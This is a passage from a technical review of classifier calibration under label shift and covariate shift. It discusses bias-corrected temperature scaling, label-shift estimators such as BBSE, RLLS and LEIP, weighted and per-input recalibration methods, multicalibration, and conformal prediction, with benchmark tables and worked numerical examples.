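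Matrix inversion still returns 20%, because the predicted classes and their error rates have not changed. But even with the correct weights, 0.4 and 1.6, the adapted predictions can be wrong. An output of 0.99 becomes 0.96, although only 69% of these cases are positive. The engineer could instead retrain the network on weighted source data, but Alexandari and colleagues cite evidence that this works less well than expected for deep networks. Adapting the outputs takes much less computation, but it requires calibration whichever method supplies the weights.

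### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Temperature scaling often fails to correct the average probability of each class, because its one parameter can only make all predictions more or less extreme. If a network gives cats too much probability on average and dogs too little, no temperature is likely to correct both. On CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling left a much larger gap between the average predictions and the true class proportions than methods with a separate adjustment for each class.

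Their bias-corrected version adds one fitted number $b_y$ per class to the scaled logits $z_y$:

$$f_y(x) = \frac{\exp(z_y/T + b_y)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T + b_j)}.$$

The slope of the average log loss with respect to $b_y$ is the average predicted probability of class $y$ minus the fraction of cases in that class. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the two are equal on the recalibration data. With two classes, the method is equivalent to Platt scaling. Vector scaling is more flexible because it also multiplies each class's logit by its own number.

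Class-level bias also affects how to choose the source proportions $p_s(y)$ in the likelihood. Saerens and colleagues count the source labels, while Alexandari and colleagues average the classifier's predictions over held-out source data. Suppose that half of the source cases are positive but the predictions average 0.6, and that the target is identical to the source. If the source proportion is the counted value of 0.5, the first update moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, even though nothing has shifted. If it is the average prediction of 0.6, the estimate starts at 0.6 and stays there, so the weight is correctly 1. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data, averaging is the only choice that leaves the estimate unchanged when there is no shift.

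The difference was large on a set of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, 73% of which were healthy. After temperature scaling, adapting the predictions raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points when the source class proportions were estimated by averaging the model's predictions, but lowered it by 65 to 92 points when they were estimated by counting labels. After bias correction, the two methods gave identical results, as expected when the average predictions equal the class fractions.

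### Benchmark results

Alexandari and colleagues compared the estimators on several image datasets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they drew random class proportions for the target, either far from equal (severe shift) or nearly equal (mild shift). For the retinal photographs, they changed the share of healthy eyes. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, as medians over 100 trials with the largest samples. The BBSE and RLLS columns use versions that average predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes.

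| Data and target | Likelihood, uncalibrated | Likelihood, temperature scaling | Likelihood, bias-corrected | BBSE, bias-corrected | RLLS, bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe shift | 0.00795 | 0.00693 | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |
| CIFAR-100, severe shift | 1.716 | 0.305 | 0.116 | 0.304 | 0.236 |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift | 0.363 | 0.139 | 0.088 | 0.097 | 0.073 |
| Retina, 90% healthy | 0.0567 | 0.0527 | 0.0104 | 0.0142 | 0.0225 |
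| Retina, 50% healthy | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.464 | 0.423 |

Bias-corrected calibration reduced the error of maximum likelihood by a factor of 36 on CIFAR-10 under severe shift, while temperature scaling barely helped. Calibration made much less difference to BBSE and RLLS, which were usually more accurate than maximum likelihood when the network was uncalibrated. After bias correction, maximum likelihood had the lowest error in four of the five rows. RLLS, which shrinks the weights towards 1, did best on CIFAR-100 under mild shift, where the true weights are close to 1.

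Better weights also improved the predictions. When 90% of the eyes were healthy, adaptation raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points without calibration, 2.1 with temperature scaling and 3.7 with bias correction.

The ECE of the top label was a poor guide to which recalibration map would work. On the retinal photographs, vector scaling without the class terms $b_y$ and bias-corrected temperature scaling had nearly the same ECE, at 2.05% and 2.08%. But when 90% of the eyes were healthy, the errors of their estimated weights were 0.080 and 0.010, respectively. Their log losses differed clearly, at 0.539 and 0.509, and Alexandari and colleagues found that log loss generally predicted the benefit for adaptation better than ECE did.

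### Which kind of calibration is enough

Garg and colleagues prove that canonical calibration is enough for maximum likelihood if the classifier's confusion matrix, computed from average probabilities, is invertible. The classifier need not output the true probability for each input.

The proof treats the output vector $f(x)$ as the input. Label shift still holds for $f(x)$, because any function of the input has the same distribution within each class in the source and the target. The classifier is canonically calibrated, so its outputs are the correct class probabilities given $f(x)$. The likelihood is therefore correct for the outputs, even if the classifier ignores much of the original input. With unlimited data, the likelihood is highest when the mixture of the outputs' class distributions matches their distribution in the target. Because the matrix is invertible, only one set of proportions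 gives this match.

With three or more classes, class-wise calibration does not guarantee that maximum likelihood recovers the target class proportions. Garg and colleagues construct a class-wise calibrated model with six equally common output vectors, similar to the one in the first section's table. When the target proportions are 80%, 10% and 10%, maximum likelihood returns 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%, even with unlimited target data.

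Garg and colleagues use bias-corrected temperature scaling as a substitute for canonical calibration in their experiments. This method matches the average probability of each class but does not guarantee canonical calibration, so the evidence that it is good enough is empirical.

They also separate the two sources of error. With high probability and under mild conditions,

$$\|\hat w - w\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt m} + B\,\mathcal{E}(f)\right),$$

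where $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is the root-mean-square canonical calibration error on the source, $A$ and $B$ are constants, and $\sigma$ measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. More target inputs reduce only the sampling term, $A/\sqrt m$. The overconfident classifier in the running example would still give 25.5% with a million target cases. Reducing $\mathcal{E}(f)$ requires more labelled source data or a recalibration map that fits better.

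The curvature $\sigma$ explains why maximum likelihood can be more accurate than BBSE. A confusion matrix is a coarse form of calibration, since it replaces each prediction with the class frequencies among all cases with the same predicted class. This loses nothing in the running example, where the classifier has only two outputs. But suppose a calibrated classifier outputs 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 equally often on a balanced source. The matrix combines outputs of 0.6 and 1, although 1 is certain and 0.6 is only slightly better than a guess. For 1,000 target cases with 20% positives, the standard error of the estimated proportion of positives is 2.5 percentage points with the matrix and 1.8 with all four outputs.

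To check this explanation, Garg and colleagues maximised the likelihood using only the coarse probabilities from the confusion matrix. The results were about the same as BBSE's, so the advantage comes from the finer probabilities rather than from maximising a likelihood instead of inverting a matrix. With bias-corrected probabilities, the mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than with the matrix methods, depending on the size of the shift.

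### Incremental and online estimators

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, replace the averages in expectation-maximisation with counts of predicted classes. Their method, LEIP, first counts how many of the most confident target predictions fall in each class. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, adapting each prediction to the current counts and then adding the most probable class to those counts. Finally, it adapts all the predictions and counts the classes again.

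LEIP had the lowest error of the methods tested on CIFAR-10 with bias-corrected temperature scaling. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, averaged over 50 random shifts, with 4,000 cases for calibration.

| Shift and calibration | RLLS | Maximum likelihood | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, uncalibrated | 0.0026 | 0.0104 | 0.0094 |
| Severe, bias-corrected | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |
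| Mild, bias-corrected | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

LEIP only needs the most probable class to be right after adaptation, a weaker requirement than canonical calibration, but it also needs an accurate classifier whose predictions are mostly confident. In the running example, the initial count is 26%. Adapting an output of 0.9 to that proportion gives 0.76, which still counts as a whole positive case, so LEIP returns 26% even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated. The good results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST may therefore not carry over to harder tasks, where many predictions are uncertain.

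Zhang and colleagues disagree with Alexandari and colleagues about which source proportions to use. Zhang and colleagues got better results when they computed weights by dividing the estimated target proportions by counted source proportions rather than by average predictions. With counted proportions, maximum likelihood and LEIP outperformed RLLS even without good calibration. A bias-corrected calibration map is safer because it makes the counted proportions and average predictions nearly equal.

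They also found that, under severe shift, adaptation raised accuracy slightly but substantially lowered the average share of each class that the classifier correctly identified. The share fell because adaptation lowers the predicted probabilities of rare classes. For example, with weights of 0.4 for the positive class and 1.6 for the negative class, an output of 0.7 falls to 0.37, so the prediction changes from positive to negative. If the outputs are calibrated, 0.37 is the correct probability, and predicting negative minimises the number of errors. When missing a rare class is especially harmful, lowering the threshold for acting is better than leaving the probabilities unadapted.

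All these methods process a batch of target cases, but sometimes the cases arrive one at a time. Researchers have studied online estimators since 2021, mostly using forms of gradient descent. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, modify expectation-maximisation instead. They put a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for proportions, on the target proportions. Its parameters $\alpha_y$ enter the update as if they were extra cases:

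$$\pi_y \;\propto\; \alpha_y - 1 + \sum_i \tilde f_y(x_i).$$

The online version updates the proportions after each new case, so the work per update does not grow with the number of cases already seen. After each step, it resets $\alpha_y$ to a large multiple of the current $\pi_y$, which keeps the next estimate close to the last one. A larger multiple gives smaller steps, which makes the estimate more accurate but slower to follow a change.

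Hu and Barria tested both versions on CIFAR-100 with unequal classes in both the training and test data. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated class proportions. When the rarest training class had about a tenth as many examples as the most common, and the test classes were even more unequal, the divergence was 0.079 for the batch version, 0.108 for the online version, 0.145 for BBSE and 0.190 for ordinary maximum likelihood. When the training classes were more balanced, the online version (0.082) did worse than BBSE (0.069). The choice of method hardly affected accuracy in that setting, with all four methods between 68.1% and 68.5%.

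### Shifts that differ between groups

Class proportions may change differently across groups, which violates the label-shift assumption. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, give the example of a disease that affects 20% of younger people and 40% of older people in the source population. In the target population, where prevention for older people is worse, it affects 10% of younger people and 50% of older people. If the two age groups are the same size, the overall rate is 30% in both populations, so the class weights are all 1 and a correction based on them changes nothing.

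Their model allows the class probabilities to depend on chosen features $z$, such as age. It assumes that the remaining features $x$, such as symptoms, have the same distribution in source and target among people with the same class and the same $z$. The weight then depends on both the class and $z$:

$$p_t(y\mid x,z) \;\propto\; \frac{p_t(y\mid z)}{p_s(y\mid z)}\;p_s(y\mid x,z).$$

Suppose the source model gives a younger patient and an older patient each a 0.6 probability of disease. For the older patient, the weights are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for disease and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for no disease, so the adapted probability is 0.69. For the younger patient, the weights are 0.5 for disease and 1.125 for no disease, so the adapted probability is 0.40.

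Teisseyre and Mielniczuk model the unknown $p_t(y \mid z)$ with a logistic regression and fit it by expectation-maximisation, much as Saerens and colleagues fitted a single set of proportions. On simulated data and MIMIC, a database of hospital records, the adapted predictions had a higher balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) than those of existing methods. The advantage over label-shift methods was particularly large when the overall class proportions had not changed. The user has to choose $z$ in advance. The estimates will also usually be noisier than those for a single set of proportions, because the method must estimate from the target data how the proportions vary with $z$.

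## Recalibrating a classifier for unlabelled target data

Adapting a classifier to new class proportions, as in the last section, assumes that nothing else has changed. Often the inputs change as well, because the images come from another camera or the patients from another clinic. An engineer then has to recalibrate the classifier using target inputs that usually have no labels.

### How calibration changes under shift

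In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published an influential comparison of neural networks under shift. Temperature scaling worked well on data like the training data, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that it often failed under even moderate shift.

Their own experiments on satellite images gave a similar result. They took 16 image encoders, trained a linear classifier on top of each, and corrupted the test images with simulated clouds and other disturbances. On two datasets of colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite data had an ECE of 0.023 on clean images and 0.44 at the third level of cloud. For encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, the ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.25. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several networks kept calibration from worsening. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled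 it on clean images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but confidence stayed so high that a rule for withholding uncertain predictions would have withheld almost none.

Shift can improve the calibration of an underconfident network. Hekler and colleagues tested old and recent architectures on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, most made by blurring, fogging or otherwise corrupting the images. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, which worsened the calibration of the older, overconfident networks but partly cancelled the underconfidence of the recent ones. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by the original procedure, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent ones.

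Recalibrating a recent network on source data removes its underconfidence and therefore this protection. For a network called EVA, temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. The protection probably comes from pretraining on very many similar photographs. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on skin lesion images, even the recent ones became worse calibrated as corruption lowered their accuracy.

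The broadest comparison of remedies is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners, new tissue-staining procedures and new wildlife camera locations. They combined five ways of training with ten recalibration methods. Two of these were designed for shift, but neither was reliably better than simpler methods.

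Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the recalibration data, at about a tenth of its size. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Temperature scaling with the extra images did at least as well as the energy-based method from which they took the idea. The textures probably help by pushing the fitted map towards lower confidence, which is what an overconfident network needs under shift. This would also explain why calibration on the source often got worse. For averages of three networks, the extra images did more harm than good, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked better.

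None of these methods uses data from the target, so they make a network less confident in general rather than by the amount a particular target requires. Unlabelled target inputs can provide some of the information needed to estimate that amount.

### When calibration carries over

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.8 for two groups of cases that are equally common in the source. The label is true for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, so the output is calibrated. In the target, group A makes up 10% of the cases with this output and group B 90%. The true rate is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.08, although the rate within each group is the same as in the source.

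Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, turn this observation into an exact condition. Write $\eta(x)$ for the true probability of the label given the input, which is the same in source and target under covariate shift. The true frequency at a score $q$ is the same in both if and only if

$$E_s[\eta(X)\mid f(X)=q] = E_t[\eta(X)\mid f(X)=q].$$

The proof is that, among cases with score $q$, the label's frequency is the average of $\eta(x)$, so the two frequencies are equal exactly when the two averages are. In the example, the averages are 0.80 and 0.72. The same argument works for top-label, class-wise and canonical calibration, with the score replaced by the top probability, one class's probability or the whole probability vector, respectively.

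The condition is much weaker than requiring the inputs to have the same distribution. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the input is a number $x$, normally distributed around −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The classifier outputs $1 - x^2/4$ and the true probability is $1 - |x|/2$. For example, only $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ receive a score of 0.75, and the true probability is 0.5 at both, so the true rate at that score is 0.5 whatever the proportion of each input. The classifier is equally miscalibrated in source and target, which shows that the condition does not remove calibration error.

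A classifier that outputs exactly $\eta(x)$ satisfies the condition under every covariate shift, because all cases with the same score have the same true probability.

### Weighted temperature scaling

As the first section explained, one can fit a recalibration map on source data weighted to resemble the target. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, and Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed versions of this method in the same year. The steps are:

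1. Run the trained network on held-out labelled source images and on unlabelled target images, and keep the features from one of its last layers.
2. Train a domain classifier to tell the source features from the target features, and convert its odds into a weight $w(x_i)$ for each labelled source image.
3. Choose the temperature $T$ that minimises the weighted log loss on the source images, $-\sum_i w(x_i)\log f_T(x_i)_{y_i}$, where $f_T(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability given to the correct label after dividing the logits by $T$.
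4. Divide the logits of all target images by this $T$.

In the example, the correct weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for group A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for group B. The weighted rate in the source is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.7 = 0.72, which equals the rate in the target. If 0.8 is the classifier's only output, the weighted log loss is lowest at a temperature of 1.47, which lowers the output to 0.72. The classifier is then calibrated on the target, but it still gives both groups the same probability, which is 0.18 too low for group A and 0.02 too high for group B.

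Pampari and Ermon first tested the method with correct weights. They trained a small network to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images and used different class ratios in the source and target data. The table shows the target ECE after temperature scaling, averaged over ten random splits.

| Class ratio, source → target | Uncalibrated | Unweighted | Weighted | Fitted on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
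| 1:4 → 4:1 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 5:1 → 1:3 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 2:3 → 5:1 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2:5 → 3:4 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Recalibrating with the correct weights worked almost as well as recalibrating with target labels. However, this experiment changes the class proportions, which is label shift, so the weights depend only on the class. Pampari and Ermon can treat it as covariate shift because each image almost always clearly belongs to one of the two classes. The experiment therefore confirms the identity but does not test the hard part, estimating the weights from images. With enough random noise added to the weights, weighted recalibration did worse than no recalibration. It could also do worse than unweighted recalibration when few labelled images were available for recalibration.

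They then estimated the weights with a domain classifier for 20 source-target pairs. The data included two sets of handwritten digits, office objects photographed in three ways, and household objects shown as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Averaging their results over the 20 pairs gives the following target ECEs, compared with 0.114 for the uncalibrated networks.

| Recalibration map | Unweighted | Weighted | Fitted on target labels | Pairs where weighting lowered ECE |
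|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 18 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.088 | 0.040 | 11 |

Weighting made a large difference to Platt scaling, which without weights was worse on average than no recalibration. It made little difference to temperature scaling, lowering the error in barely half of the pairs. A likely reason for the contrast is that the version of Platt scaling used here has many parameters, so it fits the source closely and its calibration worsens more when the target differs. Recalibration was clearly harmful in some cases. For example, weighted temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.036 to 0.081 for a network trained on Amazon product pictures and applied to webcam images.

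### What the weights can and cannot correct

Park and colleagues also recalibrate the domain classifier with a temperature of its own before computing the weights. They derive the method from an upper bound on the squared calibration error in the target. The bound contains the weighted Brier score on the source and a penalty for errors in the domain classifier. If no true weight exceeds $U$, this penalty is

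$$(1+U)^4\; E\big[(\hat g(X)-g(X))^2\big],$$

where $g$ is the true probability that an input comes from the source and $\hat g$ is the domain classifier's estimate. With $U = 10$, the factor is 14,641, so a root-mean-square error of just 0.01 in the domain classifier adds 1.46 to the bound. The bound is therefore useful for designing the method but cannot certify its result.

As a side effect, minimising the bound adds 1/2 to every weight. This pulls the result towards the unweighted one, much as flattening the weights does. In the example, the weights 0.2 and 1.8 become 0.7 and 2.3, and the weighted rate is 0.747 instead of 0.72.

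Their experiments separate the effect of weighting from that of feature alignment, which retrains part of the network so that a domain classifier can no longer distinguish source features from target features. The table shows the target ECE, averaged over ten runs. USPS and MNIST contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the last row uses pictures of office objects.

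| Source → target | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Weighted | Weighted, aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| DSLR camera → Amazon | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weighting alone worked very well from USPS to MNIST, but it did worse than ordinary temperature scaling from MNIST to USPS and from MNIST to SVHN. SVHN's house numbers look so different from handwritten digits that almost every MNIST image got a weight near zero. The temperature therefore depended on a few images whose weights varied greatly from run to run. Even with aligned features, the ECE from MNIST to SVHN had a mean of 0.086 and a standard deviation of 0.056.

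In the last row, recalibration on the source nearly doubled the error, and weighting made no difference. The network classified 30% of the target correctly, with an average confidence of about 96%. Only 74 source images were available for recalibration, and the network may have classified all of them correctly. The best-fitting temperature would then be zero, as Mattei and Loureiro warned, and weighting could not help because it adds no errors to a set of correct predictions. Feature alignment without weights reached an error of 0.214, so almost all of the improvement to 0.213 came from changing the network.

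Pampari and Ermon recommend computing the weights from aligned features, because the source and target overlap more in these features, which makes the weights less extreme. But if alignment removes whatever distinguishes group A from group B, the domain classifier must give both groups the same weight, and the output stays at 0.8. The covariate shift assumption also fails for such features, since cases with the same features have a true rate of 0.80 in the source and 0.72 in the target.

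### Reducing the noise

TransCal (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) is meant to make the weighted estimate less noisy. Correct weights average 1 over the source distribution. If the weights in a sample average more than 1, the sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted cases, and TransCal subtracts the estimated effect of this excess.

Suppose 100 source cases have a score of 0.8. By chance, 40 of them belong to group A, of which 36 are positive, and 60 to group B, of which 42 are positive. The weighted rate is (36 × 0.2 + 42 × 1.8)/100 = 0.828, higher than the correct 0.72. The average weight is 1.16, which is 0.16 above its expected value of 1. A regression of the weighted labels on the weights has a slope of 0.675 in the population, so this excess accounts for 0.675 × 0.16 = 0.108 of the weighted rate. Subtracting it leaves 0.720. Statisticians call this the control variate method.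 TransCal applies it to a weighted estimate of the target's calibration error and chooses the temperature that minimises this estimate. It also flattens the weights by raising them to a learned power.

A control variate reduces noise from an unrepresentative sample, but it doesn't correct for a domain classifier that gives the wrong weights. If the wrong weights still average 1, the control variate leaves the estimate unchanged.

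### A temperature for each input

A single temperature makes every prediction less confident by the same rule, even for target images that look just like source images. *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2023) instead adjusts each prediction by how familiar the input is. If $z_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$, the adjusted probability is

$$f_y(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{p_s(x)}{p_t(x)}\,z_y(x)\right).$$

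The ratio here is the inverse of the importance weight, so this amounts to temperature scaling with $T = w(x)$. Inputs more common in the target than in the source get a temperature above 1, which makes their predictions less confident.

The formula is the solution to a game. One player chooses predictions to minimise the log loss on the target, and an opponent chooses the target's label probabilities to maximise it. The opponent's choice must match certain averages in the labelled source data. This constrains the opponent most where source data are plentiful, so the best predictions are more confident there than elsewhere.

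The formula protects against a worst case and is not a rule for calibration. Applying it to an already trained classifier in the earlier example would change a prediction of 0.8 to 0.999 for group A and to 0.68 for group B, while the true rates are 0.9 and 0.7. The method therefore uses the formula throughout training, so that the network can adapt its logits to it. The domain classifier also learns from the prediction task, so its ratios need not match the true density ratios and work more like a learned measure of familiarity.

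The method did very well on ImageNet-V2, which records the share of human annotators who recognised the labelled object in each image. On images where at most 20% of annotators recognised the object, the ECE was 0.269 with ordinary training, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.013 with the new method. On images where at least 80% did, it was 0.032, 0.025 and 0.002 respectively. In later tests by Dong and colleagues, however, the new method's ECE ranged from 0.034 to 0.42, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the kind of shift.

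### Pseudo-targets and the expectation consistency loss

PseudoCal, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids density ratios by making a labelled substitute for the target data. It blends pairs of unlabelled target images, with one image dominating the blend, and labels the result with the network's own prediction for the dominant image. It then fits an ordinary temperature on these examples. The method relies on the network matching these labels, at each level of confidence, about as often as it classifies real target images correctly. Nothing guarantees that it will, which Dong and colleagues identify as the method's main weakness.

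Their own method trains the network to satisfy the condition for calibration to carry over. The expectation consistency loss is

$$E_{q}\,\Big|\,E_s[\hat\eta(X)\mid f(X)=q] - E_t[\hat\eta(X)\mid f(X)=q]\,\Big|,$$

where $q$ follows the distribution of the classifier's scores in the target and $\hat\eta$ is an estimate of the true label probability. To compute the loss, they sort the scores into bins and compare the average of $\hat\eta$ over the source cases and the target cases in each bin. They add the result to the usual training loss. Small training batches would give noisy averages, and the absolute value would turn that noise into an upward bias, as in the plugin estimate of calibration error. They therefore carry running averages from one batch to the next.

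The method depends on the estimate $\hat\eta$, which comes from an additional output layer trained, and optionally recalibrated, on labelled source data. If this layer gives 0.9 for group A and 0.7 for group B, the loss at a score of 0.8 is |0.80 − 0.72| = 0.08, and training pushes the network to give the groups different scores. If the layer also gives 0.8 for both groups, the loss is 0 and the error remains. A layer that was exactly right for every target input would make the loss unnecessary, because its output would already be the calibrated probability. The method is most useful when $\hat\eta$ is wrong for individual inputs but roughly right on average at each score.

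Dong and colleagues compared the methods on digits, on the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS, and on sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In each digit or PACS task, one collection of images was the target and the others combined were the source. The table shows five of their 24 comparisons, with the target ECE averaged over ten runs.

| Target (network) | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | TransCal | Density-adjusted softmax | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | Target labels |
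|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (LeNet-5) | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| SVHN (LeNet-5) | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.237 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| PACS paintings (ResNet50) | 0.331 | 0.319 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| PACS cartoons (Wide-ResNet50) | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.237 | 0.084 | 0.162 | 0.076 | 0.027 |
| ImageNet sketches (ViT-L) | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.327 | 0.271 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.015 |

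Ordinary temperature scaling barely reduced the calibration error, and TransCal removed anywhere from none to about half of it. Among the methods without target labels, the new loss gave the lowest error in all 15 comparisons on PACS and ImageNet sketches. It often beat the next best method by less than one percentage point, but the next best method was not always the same. PseudoCal was close behind on paintings but failed on SVHN, where the density-adjusted softmax came second. Across all 24 comparisons, the new loss changed accuracy by −1.5 to +2.1 percentage points.

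The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because that method retrains the network, while temperature scaling, TransCal and PseudoCal each fit only a temperature to a trained one. At least one of the paper's tables is also probably mislabelled. Another table contrasts low calibration errors on the source with high ones on the target, but its source figures are identical, down to the standard deviations, to the errors listed elsewhere for networks recalibrated with target labels.

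Even the best method leaves a large calibration error when the shift is large. On SVHN, its ECE was still about 20 times that of recalibration with target labels.

### Predictors calibrated for many groups in advance

The classifier in the example fails on the target because it predicts 0.8 for two groups with different true rates. If it predicted 0.9 for group A and 0.7 for group B, it would stay calibrated for any mix of the two. One can therefore try to correct a classifier for many groups before knowing the target. This approach applies multicalibration, described earlier for importance weights, to the predicted labels.

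Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, give a general definition. For the squared loss, a predictor $f$ is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ if

$$\big|E_s[h(X,f(X))\,(f(X)-Y)]\big| < \alpha$$

for every function $h$ in a chosen collection. For example, $h$ can be 1 for members of group A with scores between 0.75 and 0.85 and 0 for everyone else. Members of group A are half of the source, and their true rate is 0.9, so the left side is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the classifier fails.

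Boosting corrects such failures one at a time. In each round, the algorithm fits simple models to the current errors to find a function $h$ on which the predictor is biased. It measures the bias on separate validation data, moves the predictions a small step to reduce it, and stops when the remaining bias is small enough. In the example, it would gradually raise the scores of group A towards 0.9 and lower those of group B towards 0.7.

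The guarantee transfers to a target through the importance-weighting identity:

$$E_t[h\,(f(X)-Y)] = E_s[w(X)\,h\,(f(X)-Y)].$$

The right-hand side is small if the collection contains the function $w(X)\,h$, or if functions in the collection add up to it. In the example, the weight is 0.2 on group A and 1.8 on group B. If the bias on each group is below $\alpha$ in the source, the bias on the target is below $0.2\alpha + 1.8\alpha = 2\alpha$. Nobody has to estimate the weights if they vary only with characteristics the algorithm has checked.

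Kim and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 under the name "universal adaptability" and applied it to national health surveys. Ye and Li extend the theory to weaker assumptions and to several sources at once. They recommend the approach when there are many targets, or when privacy rules prevent repeated access to the data. The approach's success depends on how well the chosen functions can represent the density ratio.

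Multicalibration can also make predictions on the source data less accurate overall. Ye and Li find that this can happen when boosting runs for too long and overfits, so they stop early. Even accurate models need multicalibration. In Ye and Li's simulations, a random forest predicted better overall than a linear model but could still have a larger bias within groups.

### Recalibration under label shift

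When the class proportions have changed, each source case should get the weight of its class, estimated by the methods of the last section, instead of a covariate weight. LaSCal, which Popordanoska and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses class weights to estimate the calibration error on the target data without target labels, then fits a temperature that minimises this estimate.

The estimated true rate at a given score in the target is the weight for positives times the share of source cases that are positive and have that score, divided by the share of target inputs with that score. In the last section's example, the estimate at a score of 0.9 is 0.4 × 45%/26% = 0.69, as before, so the calibration error there is 0.21.

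A temperature alone cannot correct this error. The rate falls from 0.9 to 0.69 at the upper score and from 0.1 to 0.03 at the lower one, so the upper prediction should become less confident and the lower one more confident. A temperature moves both predictions towards 0.5 or both away from it. If the classifier is calibrated on the source, adapting its probabilities with the class weights, as Saerens and colleagues do, corrects both scores exactly. A temperature chosen for the target is more useful when the classifier is also overconfident or underconfident in general.

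## Prediction intervals and sets under shift

Sometimes a user needs only an interval or set that contains the true outcome, say, 90% of the time, rather than a probability for every outcome. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds such sets around any trained model. It ranks the model's errors on held-out cases and uses a high quantile as the half-width of the interval. Suppose the held-out errors are 1, 2, …, 9 and the user wants 80% coverage. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and so at most 8. The interval extends 8 on each side of the prediction. In general, with $n$ held-out errors and a desired coverage of $1-\alpha$, the half-width is the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is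 $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.

The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution, although a poor model gives wide intervals. Holding out data for calibration leaves less for training. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) analyses a cross-validated version that uses every case for both. This version guarantees coverage of only roughly $1-2\alpha$, but it usually reaches $1-\alpha$ in practice.

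### Weighting the held-out errors

Under covariate shift, the new case's error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, work out the correct probabilities. Suppose someone knows all $n+1$ cases but not which of them is the new one. If case $i$ is the new one, it came from the target and the others came from the source. The density of that arrangement is

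$$p_t(x_i,y_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p_s(x_j,y_j) = w(x_i)\prod_{j}p_s(x_j,y_j).$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so the probability that case $i$ is the new one is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. At a new input $x$, the half-width is therefore the smallest held-out error $r$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,r_i\le r} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i} w(x_i) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The new case's weight, $w(x)$, appears only in the denominator. The new case's error is unknown, so the method treats it as larger than all the others.

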